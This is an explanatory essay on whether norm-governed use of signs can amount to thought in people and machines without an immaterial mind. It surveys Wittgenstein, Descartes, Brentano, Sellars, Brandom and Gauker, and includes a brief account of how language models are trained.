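# Can sign use governed by social norms amount to thought, in people and in machines, without an immaterial mind?

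## What does it mean to say that a mind is, or is not, immaterial?

Some philosophers hold that having a concept, an intention or a memory consists in being able to use words and other signs in ways that a community treats as correct or incorrect. If they are right, we can explain these things without an immaterial mind. The idea owes most to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), and two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, later built detailed theories on it. It also bears on whether a computer program that has learned to use language could think.

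Suppose a woman tells a friend, "I remember promising to call, and I intend to." Her words express a memory and an intention. If someone records them and plays the recording in an empty room, the sounds are the same, but nothing in the room remembers or intends anything. We need to explain what the speaker had that the recording lacks.

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) tests the idea that words get their meaning from something that goes on inside the speaker as she says them. Wittgenstein asks readers to say a sentence with understanding, and then to leave out the words and do only what accompanied them. It is hard to know what would count as doing this. Wittgenstein thought that such difficulties lead people to talk of spirits, because when they cannot find a bodily act for a phrase to name, they suppose that it names a mental one.

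He himself answers by pointing to the speaker's surroundings. She could promise only because people have a practice of promising. She can say whom she promised and roughly when, and if she fails to call, her friend may complain and she will owe an excuse. None of this is true of the recording. Wittgenstein similarly remarks that nobody could intend to play chess if the technique of the game did not exist. The speaker may well have had a pang or a mental picture too, but a pang does not by itself amount to remembering a promise.

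### Three senses of "immaterial"

The word "immaterial" covers at least three different claims about the mind, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) believed that the mind is a non-physical thing. He held that there are two kinds of substance: matter, which essentially takes up space, and mind, which essentially thinks. On this view, which philosophers call substance dualism, a person's mind and body are two separate things.

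One can also hold that thinking is a non-physical activity without saying that a non-physical thing performs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* traces an argument for this to Aristotle. A sense organ's physical make-up limits what it can respond to, which is why the eye responds to light but not to sound. If the intellect worked through a bodily organ, it would be limited in the same way. But people can think about any kind of material object, so, on this argument, the intellect has no organ. Aristotle nevertheless took the soul to be the form of the living body, roughly the way the body is organised, and many modern Aristotelians deny that he believed in a separate mental substance, though scholars still dispute this reading. The argument looks shaky because it treats thinking about sound as a way of sensing sound.

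The weakest claim is only about description, and says that psychological terms cannot be replaced with physical ones. Something is water if and only if it is H2O, so a chemist could replace the word "water" with "H2O" and lose no information. No phrase from physics could replace "hurricane" in this way, because hurricanes do not all share one physical structure. Yet each hurricane is nothing more than a mass of atoms moving in a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that many psychological descriptions are irreducible in this sense. Some go further and hold that conscious experience involves extra, non-physical properties, but the hurricane example does not support that view.

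A person who rejects substance dualism may still think, with Aristotle, that no organ does the work of the intellect. Or she may think that brains do all of it, but that the language of physics cannot capture what they do. For example, people can make a promise with a nod, a signature or a text message, and probably no physical description fits all promises and nothing else. That makes promises irreducible in the way that hurricanes are, but it gives no reason to believe in souls.

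### Descartes's language test

Descartes did think there was a reason, and it concerned language. In Part V of *Discourse on the method* (1637), he imagines machines that look like human beings and imitate our actions as closely as possible. He thinks we could still tell them apart from real people. One could build a machine that utters words, even words suited to what is done to it. It might ask what we want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But he thinks no machine could arrange its words in various ways so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can.

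He adds a further test, which explains his confidence. He writes that reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion, while the parts of a machine need a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that a machine could not, in practice, contain enough different arrangements to cope with everything in life as people do.

Descartes also applied the tests to animals. He argued that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs of their own. He concluded that animals lack reason, not the organs of speech. He then argued that the rational soul could not have arisen from matter, that God must have created it expressly, and that we have grounds to judge it immortal because it does not depend on the body.

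The argument thus runs from a limit on mechanism to a non-physical thing. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and an early critic of artificial intelligence, saw where it was weak. As Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), points out, it draws its plausibility from the assumption that a machine can be in only a fairly small number of states. A modern computer has so many that it could, at least in principle, respond to what would look like an indefinite number of situations. (Dreyfus had his own doubts about thinking machines, but they concerned the lack of a body and not the lack of a soul.)

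Events have since supported him on this point. Present chatbots reply appropriately to most of what people type, on subjects for which nobody prepared an answer in advance. One may conclude either that chatbots think or that apt conversation was never enough to show thought. Either way, the argument from conversation to a soul fails, because it assumed that matter alone could not produce the conversation. People may still have souls, but their ability to converse is poor evidence that they do.

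### Intentionality

Even if a machine can produce the right words, one may doubt that they are about anything. The speaker's memory is about a promise, and her intention is about a call that she has not made and may never make. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Intentions, in the ordinary sense of meaning to do something, are only one example. Memories, beliefs, fears and sentences also have intentionality.

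The philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) brought the notion into modern discussion in 1874, when he proposed it as the feature that distinguishes the mental from the physical. Every mental phenomenon, he wrote, "includes something as object within itself", and no physical phenomenon does. In judgement one affirms or denies something, and in desire one desires something. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998), it follows that no physical science can absorb or replace psychology.

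Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, shows that Brentano wanted to give psychology a subject matter of its own and was content to leave open whether there are souls. By "physical phenomena" he meant appearances such as colours and sounds, which he took to exist only in the mind, so his thesis did not address whether brains can think. Some philosophers have argued for the soul on the grounds that tables and chairs are not about anything, and so no arrangement of physical stuff could be, but this was not Brentano's argument.

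The thesis is also open to doubt on its own terms. Mark Textor, whose book on Brentano was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that intentionality is an implausible mark of the mental. Headaches are an obvious difficulty, since it is hard to say what a headache is about. Memories and intentions are not, because to remember or intend is always to remember or intend something.

Sentences are also about things. Perhaps a sentence gets its aboutness from the thought behind it. Descartes saw it this way, since he describes people as using words to declare their thoughts to others. Or perhaps, as Sellars proposed, we have to understand the aboutness of thought on the model of the sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he rejected Descartes's mental substance but still held that there are real inner episodes of thinking. Much of the dispute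 over signs and minds is about whether the aboutness of thought explains that of sentences or the reverse.

### Norms, roles and use

Anyone who starts from the sentence has to say what gives a string of sounds its meaning, and the usual answer begins with norms. A *norm* is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect, whereas a regularity is only a pattern in what happens. If a child learning to count always says "six, seven, eight, ten", her counting is regular and predictable, but it is incorrect because she skips nine. A stone also falls in a regular way, but its fall can't be correct or incorrect because no norm applies to it.

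An observer can see only what people do, but Wittgenstein says in the *Philosophical Investigations* that she can tell there is a norm by watching how they treat mistakes. People correct a slip of the tongue in a characteristic way, which a stranger could often recognise without knowing the language. He adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, since otherwise no one could get it wrong. Norms still require some regularity. Wittgenstein says we would not call the sounds people made a language if they had no regular connection with their actions.

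A norm applies to a thing because of the job the thing does. Philosophers call the job the *role* and the physical thing that does it the *realiser*. Chess shows that a role doesn't depend on a particular realiser. In *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, Gustafsson (2014) describes a game in which an eggshell serves as the white king. When the shell breaks, the players put a silver dollar on its square and the king stays in the game. Gustafsson observes that the coin is now the king that started on e1, although the coin has never stood there. Players short of a bishop can even agree that there is one on c1 and keep track of it in their heads.

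A coin can replace a shell as the king in chess, and nobody takes this to show that the king is a ghostly object that passes from one to the other. A memory might likewise be a role and a brain state its realiser, in which case we could talk about the memory without mentioning neurons and without supposing that anything besides neurons fills that role. Such roles still depend on matter. Gustafsson notes that even two players who play blindfold have to speak or write their moves.

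Wittgenstein made the same comparison for words, saying that asking what a word really is resembles asking what a chess piece is. Gustafsson argues that the analogy has a limit. We can say that a bishop has moved illegally, rather than that some other piece has moved legally, only because the piece's starting square and later moves settle that it is a bishop. Words have no starting squares, so it is less clear what makes an odd use of a word a mistake with that word rather than a correct use of a different one.

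Wittgenstein proposes that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He is arguing against the idea that a word means the thing it stands for. When Mr N. N. dies, his name keeps its meaning, since people go on using it. This use belongs to a shared practice, so a speaker cannot say "bububu" and mean by it that she will go for a walk if it does not rain, however hard she concentrates.

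The psychologist William James, however, cited a Mr Ballard, a deaf man who recalled asking himself how the world came into being before he had learned any written language. If the memory is accurate, he had a rather sophisticated thought with no public words to put it in. Wittgenstein asks in reply whether Ballard can be sure that he has translated his wordless thought correctly. The question is fair but doesn't refute Ballard's account, and a reader who finds him credible has some reason to think that thought comes before language.

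### Language models

The programs behind today's chatbots are *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. The program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next, so the error is large when that probability was very low. It adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process over an enormous body of writing. To produce text, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Developers usually follow this with post-training, in which people or other programs rate the model's answers and the training program makes the approved kinds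 of answer more likely.

A language model learns from examples of how people use signs, and then from correction. A child learns to speak in much the same way, though she learns with a body and in the company of others. This similarity is why the account of thought as sign use seems to apply to language models.

### The argument in five steps

One can put the case for thinking machines that this account suggests as follows.

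1. Concepts are norm-governed roles of signs. To have the concept of a promise is to be able to use "promise", or some other sign, as the norms for it require.
2. We can understand mental states with content, such as memories and intentions, through such roles.
3. Physical things can realise these roles.
4. A learner who begins without these roles can acquire them.
5. So an artificial system could, in principle, have concepts and the mental states that depend on them.

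Sellars and Brandom give the fullest defences of the claim that concepts are roles of signs. Those who side with Ballard will resist the step from concepts to memories and intentions. The American philosopher James Ross denied that anything physical could realise the roles, because he thought that thought is definite in a way no physical process is. He rejects the idea that thinking is a physical activity, so denying that there are souls does not answer him. A defender of the argument can, however, grant that talk of norms is irreducible in the way that talk of hurricanes is.

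Wittgenstein himself did not draw the conclusion. He says that "But a machine surely cannot think!" is not an empirical statement, and that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. The argument also has a gap. Human beings are physical and they learn, so the third and fourth premises could both be true of them and false of anything built in a factory. The conclusion follows only if we add that the roles themselves don't require a living body, or a speaker whom others can hold to a promise.

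## How can a pattern of sign use be a concept?

If concepts are norm-governed roles of signs, then a child acquires a concept by coming to use a sign as the norms require. It is hard to explain how she could do this, as Sellars pointed out at the start of his essay "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954).

Learning a language cannot be learning to obey the rules for using its words, because a child would need to know another language first. To obey a rule, a person has to understand it, since otherwise she only happens to act in line with it. Take the rule that one may call a thing "red" only if it is red. This is a sentence about the word "red", so it belongs to a metalanguage, a language for talking about another language. A child who learned to use "red" by obeying the rule would have to know the metalanguage already. But the metalanguage has rules of its own. To learn it she would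 need a third language in which to understand those rules, a fourth for the rules of the third, and so on without end, so she could never begin.

Perhaps the child grasps the rules in thought before she has any words. Descartes could have said this, since he held that words express thoughts people already have. But if having a concept consists in using signs as norms require, those thoughts also depend on signs and norms, and we have to ask how she learned those. Someone who believes in a non-physical intellect may reply that it simply understands, without rules. That would stop the regress but leave the child's understanding unexplained.

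### Pattern-governed behaviour

Treating knowledge of a language as just regular behaviour, without rules, avoids the regress but loses the norms. A child who always counts "six, seven, eight, ten" is as regular as one who counts correctly, and nothing in the regularity makes her wrong. Any finite run of behaviour also fits many different rules, a problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. And behaviour can fit a rule by luck. If a monkey hits keys at random and types a line of good English, the rules of English played no part in producing it.

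Sellars looked for something between obeying a rule and fitting it by luck, and used bees as an analogy. A honeybee that has found flowers performs a dance whose direction and length match the direction and distance of the food. The bee does not intend to follow this pattern and presumably does not know there is one, but the match is not luck either. Bees dance this way because, over many generations, colonies that did so did better than those that did not.

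Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls behaviour *pattern-governed* when it shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to conform to it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because the agent intended the pattern. Natural selection or a parent can do the reinforcing. For example, a mother holds up a red ball, says "red", smiles when her child repeats it, and corrects the child for saying "red" of a banana. In time the child says "red" when seeing red things. The child's behaviour conforms to the norm partly because of the norm itself, since the mother had it in mind when she taught the word.

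Sellars's patterns include more than drilled responses. He warns against taking "pattern" too narrowly, and includes what Wittgenstein called knowing how to go on, as well as the patterns by which speakers build new sentences out of old parts. For example, a child who has learned "red" from balls and apples can go on to apply it to a fire engine.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

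Sellars distinguishes rules about how things should be, which he calls *ought-to-bes*, from rules of action, which he calls *ought-to-dos*. A thing can satisfy an ought-to-be without knowing the rule, as when a clock that ought to strike twelve at noon does so, though it can't understand or obey the requirement. An agent must grasp an ought-to-do in order to obey it. For example, the clock's owner ought to wind it, and to obey that rule she has to know what winding is and when to do it.

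Ought-to-be's apply to people as well as clocks. Sellars's example is feeling sorrow for the bereaved. Nobody can feel sorrow just by deciding to, so it isn't an action, yet we still say it is right to feel it. Saying "red" on seeing something red is similar. In *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, O'Shea (2018) gives roughly this rule: other things being equal, it ought to be that English speakers respond to red apples with the thought or the words "this red apple".

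Sellars connects the two kinds of rule through the trainer, who reasons that trainees ought to behave in a certain way, so trainers ought to do whatever is likely to bring that about. A mother teaching her child to speak follows an ought-to-do, which requires concepts, while the child only has to satisfy an ought-to-be, which does not. This stops the regress because the mother understands the rules of the child's first language, so the child does not have to.

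She does come to understand them later. She learns to talk about words as well as balls, to criticise what other people say and then what she says herself, and finally to propose new standards. Sellars thinks that a learner tentatively develops all these abilities at once and masters them together, rather than learning to talk about things completely before she starts to talk about words.

The mother learned from her own parents, and they from theirs, which raises the question of who trained the first trainers. The example of the bees suggests that natural selection could have produced the earliest patterns, but bees don't correct each other's dances by appealing to a rule. O'Shea thinks that Sellars regarded the evolutionary origin of rule-governed speech as something still to be explained. This leaves a gap in the history of language, but it does not bring back the original difficulty,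 because a child born today has trainers who can already talk.

### Three kinds of move

According to Sellars, the trainers teach a set of moves. *Entry moves* go from the world to a sign, as when someone sees a coin and says "Here is a penny." *Inference moves* go from sign to sign, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder." *Exit moves* go from a sign to an action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and her hand goes up. Sellars usually imagines people making these moves while thinking out loud, that is, speaking candidly and to nobody in particular.

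Sellars holds that these moves are not choices. He is answering the objection that sign use depends on thought, because people choose their words and choosing already involves thought. You can decide to look into the next room, but you can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. Inference isn't a choice either. Suppose Jones thinks "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith thinks "I am entitled to say that all men are mortal; if so, I am entitled to say that no non-mortals are men", and then says the two sentences in turn. The same two sentences occur in both cases, but only Jones infers one from the other, while Smith reasons about what he may say.

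Much of the pattern lies in what speakers avoid saying. Suppose Tom utters the sounds "It is not raining" but is also ready to assert seriously, when the weather matters to him, that it is raining and not raining. We should then hesitate to report that Tom said it was not raining, because he isn't using "not" in the usual way. Sellars thinks that words get by far the larger part of their meaning from such avoidances, and that the rules behind them do more to stop speakers from saying things than to prompt them to speak.

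### Classifying words by their function

We usually explain a foreign word by giving a familiar one, as when we say that "rot" in German means red. On Sellars's analysis, this sentence classifies "rot" by its function, as a word that does in German the job that "red" does in English. He denies that the sentence relates the word to some further thing, its meaning, though it looks as if it does.

Wilfrid Sellars introduced a notation for classifying words by their function. Ordinary quotation marks around "red" pick out an English word with a certain spelling and sound. Dots around it, as in •red•, pick out any word in any language that functions as "red" does in ours. So the German "rot" is a •red•, and so is the French "rouge". The analysis also works for words that don't seem to name anything. The German "und" is an •and•, though few people would say that it refers to an object called And.

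Dot quotes apply the distinction between role and realiser to language. "Rot" and "red" realise the same role, just as the eggshell and the silver dollar both realised the white king. Sellars remarks that two games played with different materials may turn out to be the same game, so that we can say the piece called the dame in one is the queen in the other.

The analysis also removes one motive for believing in immaterial things. Sellars thinks the sentence "'Dreieckig' in German stands for triangularity" merely classifies "dreieckig" as a •triangular•. On this reading, we don't have to treat triangularity, which has no location or weight, as a non-physical object that only a special faculty could grasp. A student has to grasp how to use a word, and a teacher can show her. The analysis leaves open the harder question of whether a physical process could ever settle exactly which use she has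 grasped.

### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom, a colleague of Sellars at Pittsburgh, starts from what people do to one another by talking, rather than from thinking out loud, which a person does alone. *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025) begins by distinguishing what somebody says from her act of saying it. If she says that cats are mammals, what she says is that cats are mammals, and her saying it is something she has done. Brandom wants to explain what is said through the act of saying it.

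According to Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, a speaker who makes a claim commits herself. Like signing a contract, making a claim binds her to more than the words themselves. A *commitment* is what a claim binds a speaker to. If she says that the cloth is scarlet, she is also committed to its being red, whether or not she has thought of that. An *entitlement* is a right to make a claim, which she may have because she looked, because she has an argument, or because someone reliable told her. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People do sometimes commit themselves to both, but then they are entitled to neither.

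Brandom says that understanding a claim means knowing what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. This is *inferentialism*, the view that an expression's meaning is fixed by what follows from it, what it follows from and what it excludes.

The view can accommodate colour words such as "red", which we apply by looking and not by inferring. O'Shea explains that neither Sellars nor Brandom denies that we apply them this way. Calling an apple red is an entry move, a response to the apple and not an inference from a premise. But the response counts as the thought that something is red only because the word also figures in inferences. The circumstances in which people apply the word are part of its role too.

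Many logic textbooks would call the argument "The cloth is scarlet, so it is red" incomplete and add the premise "Everything scarlet is red" to make it valid by its form. Sellars and Brandom think it is good as it stands, because of what "scarlet" and "red" mean. They call it a *material inference*, and they hold that such inferences come before formal logic. A child can treat "scarlet, so red" as good and "scarlet, so green" as bad before she can use "if" or "everything". Once she learns "if", she can say that one claim follows from the other, where before she could only treat the inference as good.

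Brandom argues for this order in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He says that an inference is good because of its form if it is good and stays good however we replace its non-logical words. "The cloth is scarlet and soft, so it is soft" passes this test. "The cloth is scarlet, so it is red" fails, because it becomes bad when we replace "red" with "green". We can run this test only if we can already recognise that "scarlet, so green" is a bad inference. A critic could still insist that the child tacitly believes the missing premise. But the child would then have to get from her premises to the conclusion, and if every such step required another premise, she would never get there. So at some point she must infer without a further premise, as Jones did.

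In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom also uses incompatibility to define entailment. He says that *p* entails *q* if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. For example, "scarlet" entails "red" because whatever rules out a cloth's being red all over, such as its being green all over, also rules out its being scarlet all over. "Red" does not entail "scarlet", because "crimson" rules out "scarlet" but not "red".

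### Keeping score

As a conversation goes on, each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a shop and discuss whether a piece of cloth is scarlet (a bright, slightly orange red) or crimson (a deeper, bluish red). The table shows the score that might be kept by an onlooker who accepts the usual inferences between colour words, thinks both have good eyesight, and believes what Ana says about the lighting. Each of them is excluded from endlessly many claims, so the last column lists only two.

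| Move | Speaker | Committed to | Entitled to | Excluded from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana looks at the cloth and says that it is scarlet. | Ana | scarlet, red, coloured | scarlet, red, coloured | crimson, green |
| | Ben | nothing yet | scarlet, red, coloured, on Ana's word | nothing yet |
| 2. Ben looks and says that it is crimson. | Ana | scarlet, red, coloured | red, coloured | crimson, green |
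| | Ben | crimson, red, coloured | red, coloured | scarlet, green |
| 3. Ana says that Ben saw it under a bluish lamp and that she saw it in daylight. | Ana | scarlet, red, coloured, and her claim about the light | all of these | crimson, green |
| | Ben | crimson, red, coloured | red, coloured | scarlet, green |
| 4. Ben withdraws his claim and says that it is scarlet. | Ana | as after move 3 | as after move 3 | crimson, green |
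| | Ben | scarlet, red, coloured, and Ana's claim about the light | all of these, on Ana's word | crimson, green |

Ana's first remark changes Ben's score although he has said nothing. He may now tell someone else that the cloth is scarlet and, if anyone objects, refer them to her. His claim in the second move then challenges hers. Each remains committed to a shade but has lost the right to it until somebody gives a reason. Neither has challenged the claim that the cloth is red, so both keep it. Ana's reply in the third move restores her right to "scarlet" and explains why Ben's look at the cloth doesn't give him a right to "crimson".

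Different scorekeepers can keep different scores. If Ben had refused to believe Ana about the lamp, he would still have been entitled to "crimson" on his own score. Brandom uses this to explain what it is to say that somebody knows something. When Ben grants that Ana knew the colour all along, he treats her as committed and entitled to "scarlet", and he commits himself to it as well.

Ana's right to report the colour depends on her being reliable about colours in daylight. When she says "scarlet" in good light, others can infer that the cloth is probably scarlet. O'Shea points out that Sellars and Brandom disagree about who must be able to draw this inference. Sellars holds that the speaker needs some grasp of her own reliability to know what she reports, while Brandom requires only that someone else can vouch for her. A toddler who names colours correctly but has never wondered whether she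 is good at it therefore has a stronger claim to knowledge on Brandom's account.

### The parrot

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the bird becomes as reliable as Ana. Its training was much like the child's, since a trainer made sure that it responded to the right things. So the parrot satisfies the same ought-to-be for entry moves that the child satisfies when she first says "red" in response to a ball.

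Brandom thinks the parrot still lacks the concept because it does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as entailing "That's coloured" (*Making It Explicit*, quoted by O'Shea). Sellars likewise says that thinking out loud differs from parroting in how utterances "cohere with each other and with the context in which they occur", not in a non-linguistic act of knowing the meaning that only the thinker performs.

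If the parrot had been in the shop, Ana might have used it as evidence, as she might use a colour meter. But if it had then said "That's green" of the same cloth, it would not have taken anything back. Brandom says that the parrot labels things without describing them. He calls the capacity to use concepts and reasons *sapience* and the capacity to sense or feel *sentience*. A parrot plainly has sentience.

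A young child starts out in the parrot's position. Sellars accepts this, and says that we call her early noises words only "by courtesy and anticipation". Unlike the parrot, she goes on to learn the other moves. Sellars does not say how many she needs, and Brandom asks only that she treat some inferences as good and others as bad. A parrot that also learned to say "coloured" after "red" would hardly have acquired the concept of red just by learning this. Having a concept seems to come in degrees, with the trained parrot near the bottom.

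### Do any two speakers mean the same thing?

If a word's meaning depends on all the inferences that involve it, then no two people seem to mean the same thing by any word. An electrician infers from "This wire is copper" that the wire conducts electricity, but a small child does not. So "copper" would mean something different to each of them, and they could not properly disagree about copper because they would be talking about different things. Philosophers call this the problem of *holism*, because it arises for any theory on which a word's meaning depends on the whole language.

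Sellars replies that sameness of function is a matter of degree. We say that the bowler in cricket is like the pitcher in baseball without supposing that their jobs match exactly. How similar two functions must be to count as the same depends on our purpose. Suppose that Germans used "oder" only to mean "one or the other or both" and that English speakers used "or" only to mean "one or the other but not both". We would still classify "oder" as an •or• for some purposes, because the two words have much in common, but not for others, such as drafting a contract. Sellars treats scientific change the same way. The use of "simultaneous" changed somewhat with Einstein, but we can count the old and new uses as varieties of one function.

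This is a partial answer, but it raises the question of what makes two functions similar. The electrician's "copper" resembles the child's partly because both infer "metal" from it. That helps only if "metal" has a similar function for both, which depends in turn on the words they connect with "metal", and so on through the language. The comparison has to start somewhere other than inferences between words, probably with entry and exit moves, where both can point at the same wire.

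Brandom can give a different answer, because he is concerned with the inferences that bind a speaker, not the ones she happens to draw. O'Shea takes the same distinction from the Czech philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin. If the child says that the wire is copper, she is committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, though she has never heard of electricity. She and the electrician use the same word, and the same norms apply to both. This explains how they can disagree and how he can correct her. This answer works less well where the community is divided about what follows from what, and there one may have to fall back on similarity.

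So inferentialism has to give up the idea that people share exactly the same meanings. That seems acceptable. Ana and Ben could settle their dispute because they agreed on a few inferences about colours and lamps, and they could have done so even if only one of them had known how dyers make scarlet.

### What exactly are the moves?

The philosopher Christopher Gauker, who wrote his dissertation under Sellars, thinks the theory has a more basic fault, which is that Sellars never makes clear what the moves are (*Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, 2025). He asks us to list the moves that give "dog" its meaning. We may infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog", but we may also infer it from "x is a cat". Perhaps we may infer that a friendly, furry animal that yelps and growls is a dog, but there may be friendly foxes that do that. Entry moves seem no easier to list. It can't be a rule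 that you may say "That is a dog" whenever you are looking at a dog in sunlight, because the dog may look like a sheep and you may have had only a glimpse. As for exit moves, no rule requires someone who is in the mood to pet a dog, and sees one, to pet it.

Sellars replies that when we explain a word by translating it, we rely on our feel for functions that would be difficult, and perhaps impossible in practice, to state as explicit rules. Similarly, most English speakers can tell that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule it breaks.

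Gauker knows that Sellars's way of explaining words does not require a list of moves, but he objects that without one we have no reason to be confident that the moves would distinguish every word from every other. His example seems less troublesome than he suggests. He tries to infer "dog" from a description of how the animal looks and sounds, but we can also infer it from the name of a breed. "It's a poodle, so it's a dog" is a good inference, while "It's a poodle, so it's a cat" is a bad one. We can also distinguish the words by what they exclude, since "It's a dog" rules out "It's a cat".

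But the same problem then arises for "poodle". If we replaced all our words for dogs and breeds of dog with suitable words for cats, many of the inferences would keep the same form. "Dog" means dog rather than cat because we say it when we see dogs. So inferentialism depends heavily on entry moves, and O'Shea's version of the rule for red apples begins with "other things being equal". Nobody has said in full what those other things are, so the theory's main rules are still unwritten. Speakers' habits of correction are evidence that such rules exist, but not that they are precise enough to give every word its own meaning.

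Gauker also argues that a set of rules could be clear but useless. Speakers of a language might correctly say "That's a dog", "That's a horse" and "That's a pig", but be permitted to infer only "How very nice!" from any of these. The entry moves draw useful distinctions, but those distinctions make no difference to what speakers may infer. He concludes that we need to explain why a whole set of rules helps people to cooperate, and that Sellars doesn't explain this.

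This is a weaker objection to the theory of *meaning* than it looks. In the imagined language, "dog" and "pig" would have different triggers and the same consequences, so Sellars and Brandom could call them labels, like the parrot's "red". Gauker himself allows that the moves alone might still be enough to explain what words mean. His demand for an explanation of why people have the languages they do remains, and it is fair.

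He thinks Sellars missed that explanation by concentrating on people who talk to themselves. A hungry man gains nothing by saying "Here is an edible object" before he eats it, but saying it may help a hungry friend who hasn't noticed the food. Gauker grants that conversation would be harder to bring under rules. If someone says that firewood is stacked next to the white boulder, the hearer will think about it and then do any of several things, and no rule determines which.

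Brandom's version of the account handles this example better, because his norms leave open what a hearer does next. She may fetch the wood, ignore it or tell someone else where it is. But the speaker has committed himself to there being wood by the boulder, and if she walks over and finds none, she can complain.

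## How can intentions, memories and understanding be explained through the use of signs?

Ana and Ben argued about the cloth aloud, but people do most of their thinking in silence. Suppose the woman who promised to call her friend works all afternoon without mentioning the promise, then calls at six. She remembered the promise and intended to keep it, though she said nothing that anyone could keep score of. Anyone who explains thought through the use of signs has to explain what her memory and intention were during those hours.

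Sellars explained intentions, memories and understanding through the use of signs by telling a story about an imaginary people and a man named Jones. In *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, Garfield (1989) judged it the half-century's most important piece of philosophical science fiction for epistemology and the philosophy of mind.

### The story of Jones

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars imagines ancestors whose language covers only public things, such as rocks, rain and what other people do. They have words like "not", "all" and "if", and can say that Dick would run if he saw a wolf, but they have no words for thoughts or feelings. Sellars calls their language "Rylean" after the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that talk about minds is largely talk about how people tend to behave. Sellars asks what we would have to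 add to the language before these people could recognise themselves as thinkers.

He first lets them talk about what their utterances mean. They can now say that Dick's words mean that it is raining, and that what he said is true. This gives them the idea that one thing can be about another, though so far they apply it only to speech. Next, they learn to explain what they observe by things they cannot observe. For example, if two berries look alike but only one makes people ill, they may suppose that the bad one contains something invisible.

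Then Jones appears and notices that people act intelligently both when they think out loud and when they say nothing. One hunter says "The deer will smell me from here, so I'll go round by the river", and goes round. Another goes round without a word. Jones proposes that something of the same kind happened inside both hunters, and that speech, when it comes, is the last stage of a process that starts with these inner episodes. He models the episodes on speech, so he says that they are about deer and rivers and that one can follow from another. But he doesn't claim that they involve a hidden tongue moving or any sound. Sellars adds that the episodes are not the voice some people hear in their heads, since Jones does not yet have the concept of a mental image.

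Finally, Jones teaches his theory to the others. Tom sees Dick look at the clouds and take in the washing, and says "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can reach the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones then applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour supports it, and frowns when it doesn't. In time Dick can say fairly reliably what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour. He now has what philosophers call privileged access to his thoughts, though he can still be wrong about them. Similarly, a physicist who began by inferring particles from the tracks in a cloud chamber can learn to look at a track and report a particle without having to infer it.

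Sellars does not claim that the story of Jones happened. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates it as a conditional argument: if people with certain resources learned a certain theory and received a certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. This argument doesn't require a real Jones. It shows only that people *could* have acquired the concept this way, but that is enough to answer someone who thinks the concept could come only from looking inward.

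Sellars rejects the natural assumption that a child first notices her thoughts and later learns what to call them, because he believes that nobody can notice a kind of thing without already having the concept of it. He calls his view *psychological nominalism*, by which he chiefly means that nobody is aware of kinds, resemblances or facts before acquiring a language. He warns against imagining a small child as being like one of us in a strange forest on a dark night. We would know that there were trees and paths around us and merely fail to make them out, but the child does not yet have the idea of a tree or a path. Sellars agrees that the child has sensations of red, but he denies that having such a sensation amounts to being aware *that* something is red.

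### Why Jones's theory differs from Ryle's

A follower of Ryle could say that the woman intended all afternoon to call because she was disposed to call. She would have picked up the phone if the clock had struck six, and would have said yes if a colleague had asked whether she was going to call. Sellars suspects that analyses of this kind are circular. Not all behaviour shows thought, so we have to specify intelligent behaviour, and when we try to explain "intelligent" we end up talking about thinking again.

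Jones supposes that thoughts exist and cause behaviour, as a physicist supposes that molecules exist and cause a gas's pressure by hitting the walls of its container. He does not define thoughts as tendencies to behave, just as the physicist does not define molecules as tendencies of gases to expand. Sellars says that thoughts are in speakers as molecular impacts are in gases, not as a ghost might be in a machine. When a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones holds that a silent thought, not the spoken sentence, caused him to eat. Sellars calls Jones a behaviourist only in his method, because Jones takes his evidence from behaviour but explains it with concepts that cannot be defined in terms of behaviour.

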